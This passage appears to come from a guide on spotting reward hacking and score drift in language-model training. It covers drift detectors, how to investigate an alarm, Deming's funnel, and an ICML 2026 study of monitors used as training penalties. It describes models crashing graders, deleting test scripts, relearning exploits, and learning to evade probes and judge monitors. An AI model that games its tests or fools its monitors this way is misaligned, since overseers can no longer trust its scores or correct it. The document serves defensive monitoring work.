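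AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports that on 8 November 2026 all 75 detectors had enough data to work and none had fired. They had been running for only about a month and, according to the site, will miss lasting falls of about two points or less. A developer would need to make two changes before using them on a training run, because they respond only to falls, while gaming usually raises a score, and because their running average would slowly absorb a gradual change.

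### What to do after an alarm

Grynets and colleagues recommend checking the measurement before the model. They look first for an outage, then for a fault in the test software, then check whether the metric would reward an agent that does nothing and whether the difference exceeds the noise. They examine the system itself last. They adopted this order after recording a single network outage as 109 failed migrations and finding that a judge model changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it judged them again.

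A model that crashes the grader or deletes a test script can produce what looks like an ordinary software error. The argument that a faulty instrument can look like a faulty system, but never the reverse, therefore isn't quite right for a model that may be gaming its tests. The developer should save the session logs before repairing anything, and check whether the model's own commands caused the fault.

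Evaluating the same checkpoint again takes little compute. If chance variation in one evaluation caused the alarm, the second score will almost certainly fall back inside the limits. Grynets and colleagues use a cruder rule, which counts a difference only if it exceeds the combined ranges of the repeated scores on both sides. In their simulation, with five repeats on each side, the difference has to be about 5.8 standard deviations for the rule to detect it 80% of the time. Unlike control limits, this rule becomes less sensitive with more repeats, because ranges grow with the number of scores.

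If the measurement holds up, somebody has to read the outputs. If a behaviour occurs in a tenth of the successful attempts made after the signal, a sample of thirty has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Whoever reads them also needs thirty successful attempts from the baseline, preferably shuffled together with the new ones, because almost any set of outputs looks odd to someone who expects to find cheating.

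Developers can use fresh tests to check a hypothesis they formed by reading. If the model seems to be copying published fixes, the developer can run the old and new checkpoints on bugs that have no published fix. Kübler and colleagues found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed between right and wrong in ten runs of one model, and that the remaining questions still captured 86 to 89% of the flips that compression caused. Leaving out the unchanging questions is a sensible way to save time when testing for damage, but when testing for gaming it could remove the best evidence, because a new shortcut would be most visible on a task the model has never solved.

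The team can then continue training if the fresh tests confirm a real gain and the samples show no signs of gaming, and it can set a new baseline once it knows why the scores changed. If the model has found a loophole but still uses it rarely, closing the loophole and continuing may be enough. Once the exploit is common, returning to a checkpoint from before it began is safer, because Beigi and colleagues found that a model can quickly relearn an exploit that training had apparently removed. The last point at which the CUSUM was zero gives a first estimate of how far back to go, and the team can check it against stored outputs.

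### Deming's funnel

Deming demonstrated what happens when people adjust a process without investigating first. He dropped marbles through a funnel onto a table with a marked target. The marbles scattered around the point below the funnel, even when the funnel stayed still. He then tried to improve the result by moving the funnel after every drop. If a marble landed two centimetres to the right of the target, he moved the funnel two centimetres to the left.

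Let $a_t$ be the funnel's distance from the target and $e_t$ the random error of one drop, with variance $\sigma^2$. The marble lands at $x_t = a_t + e_t$, and the adjustment gives

$$a_{t+1} = a_t - x_t = -e_t.$$

The next marble therefore lands at $x_{t+1} = e_{t+1} - e_t$, which combines its own error with the last marble's. Since the two errors are independent, the variance of its position is $2\sigma^2$, twice what it would have been if Deming had not moved the funnel.

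A developer does the same by changing a length penalty after every checkpoint to bring the average answer back to 800 tokens. If the average normally varies with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, and each correction takes full effect by the next checkpoint, the standard deviation grows to 28. Smaller corrections do less harm. If the developer corrects only a fraction $g$ of each deviation, the variance becomes

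$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{2-g},$$

which is 11% more than $\sigma^2$ for $g = 0.2$ and double for $g = 1$.

The result depends on the funnel starting out correctly aimed and staying that way. If answers are getting longer from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting the penalty can reduce the variation, and it would be a mistake not to. Control limits help the developer tell such a trend from random variation before changing the penalty.

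### When the alarm becomes part of training

An alarm can influence the model even if it never enters the reward. Suppose half of all runs involve gaming, and a chart signals in 70% of those and 10% of the others. A developer who discards every run with an alarm reduces the gamed share from 50% to 25%. This helps, but the chart missed all the gamed runs that remain, so checking it again won't identify them.

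Choosing the best checkpoint has a similar effect on the reference score. If 20 equally good checkpoints have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will average about 1.9 standard deviations above their true level. With the 1.8-point standard deviation from the first invented example, that is more than three points of apparent progress. Re-evaluating the chosen checkpoint on different tasks removes this bias.

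Putting the alarm into the reward applies far more pressure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on programming, medical advice and biography writing. The monitors were either language-model judges or probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In the programming setting, most runs with a simple penalty for flagged outputs still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved fewer problems than one trained without the loophole.

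Accuracy measured before training was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. The researchers simulated monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The model could not learn to predict the simulated monitors' random errors, but a real monitor's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn during training.

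When penalties were weak or infrequent, the exploit still increased the model's reward. Stronger penalties suppressed it more often but increased the incentive for the model to change in ways that the monitor missed. Discarding flagged outputs instead of penalising them stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to avoid a probe, although the model could still use exploits that the probe had never detected. Easier training problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest.

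The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two settings. With a more capable judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems, hacking in the medical setting fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the judge fully suppressed hacking in the biographies. A probe reduced hacking in the biographies by only nine percentage points. The ICML abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a fall from 70–100% to 0%, but the November 2026 text claims a return to pre-training levels only for some interventions and reports that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. Larger models might behave differently, and the researchers knew the loophole in advance in these settings.

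When a monitor is used in training, its flag rate on the dashboard becomes hard to interpret. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of outputs at first and 1% later. The model may have cut its exploit rate from 20% to 2% while the monitor kept catching half of the exploits. But the chart would look the same if the exploit rate had stayed at 20% and the monitor now caught only one exploit in twenty.

Adding a second judge that training never uses may not solve this. In the programming setting, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy on the runs the researchers examined, and three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34%. The alarm charts should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the monitor used in the reward, such as hidden tests or people reading a random sample of sessions.
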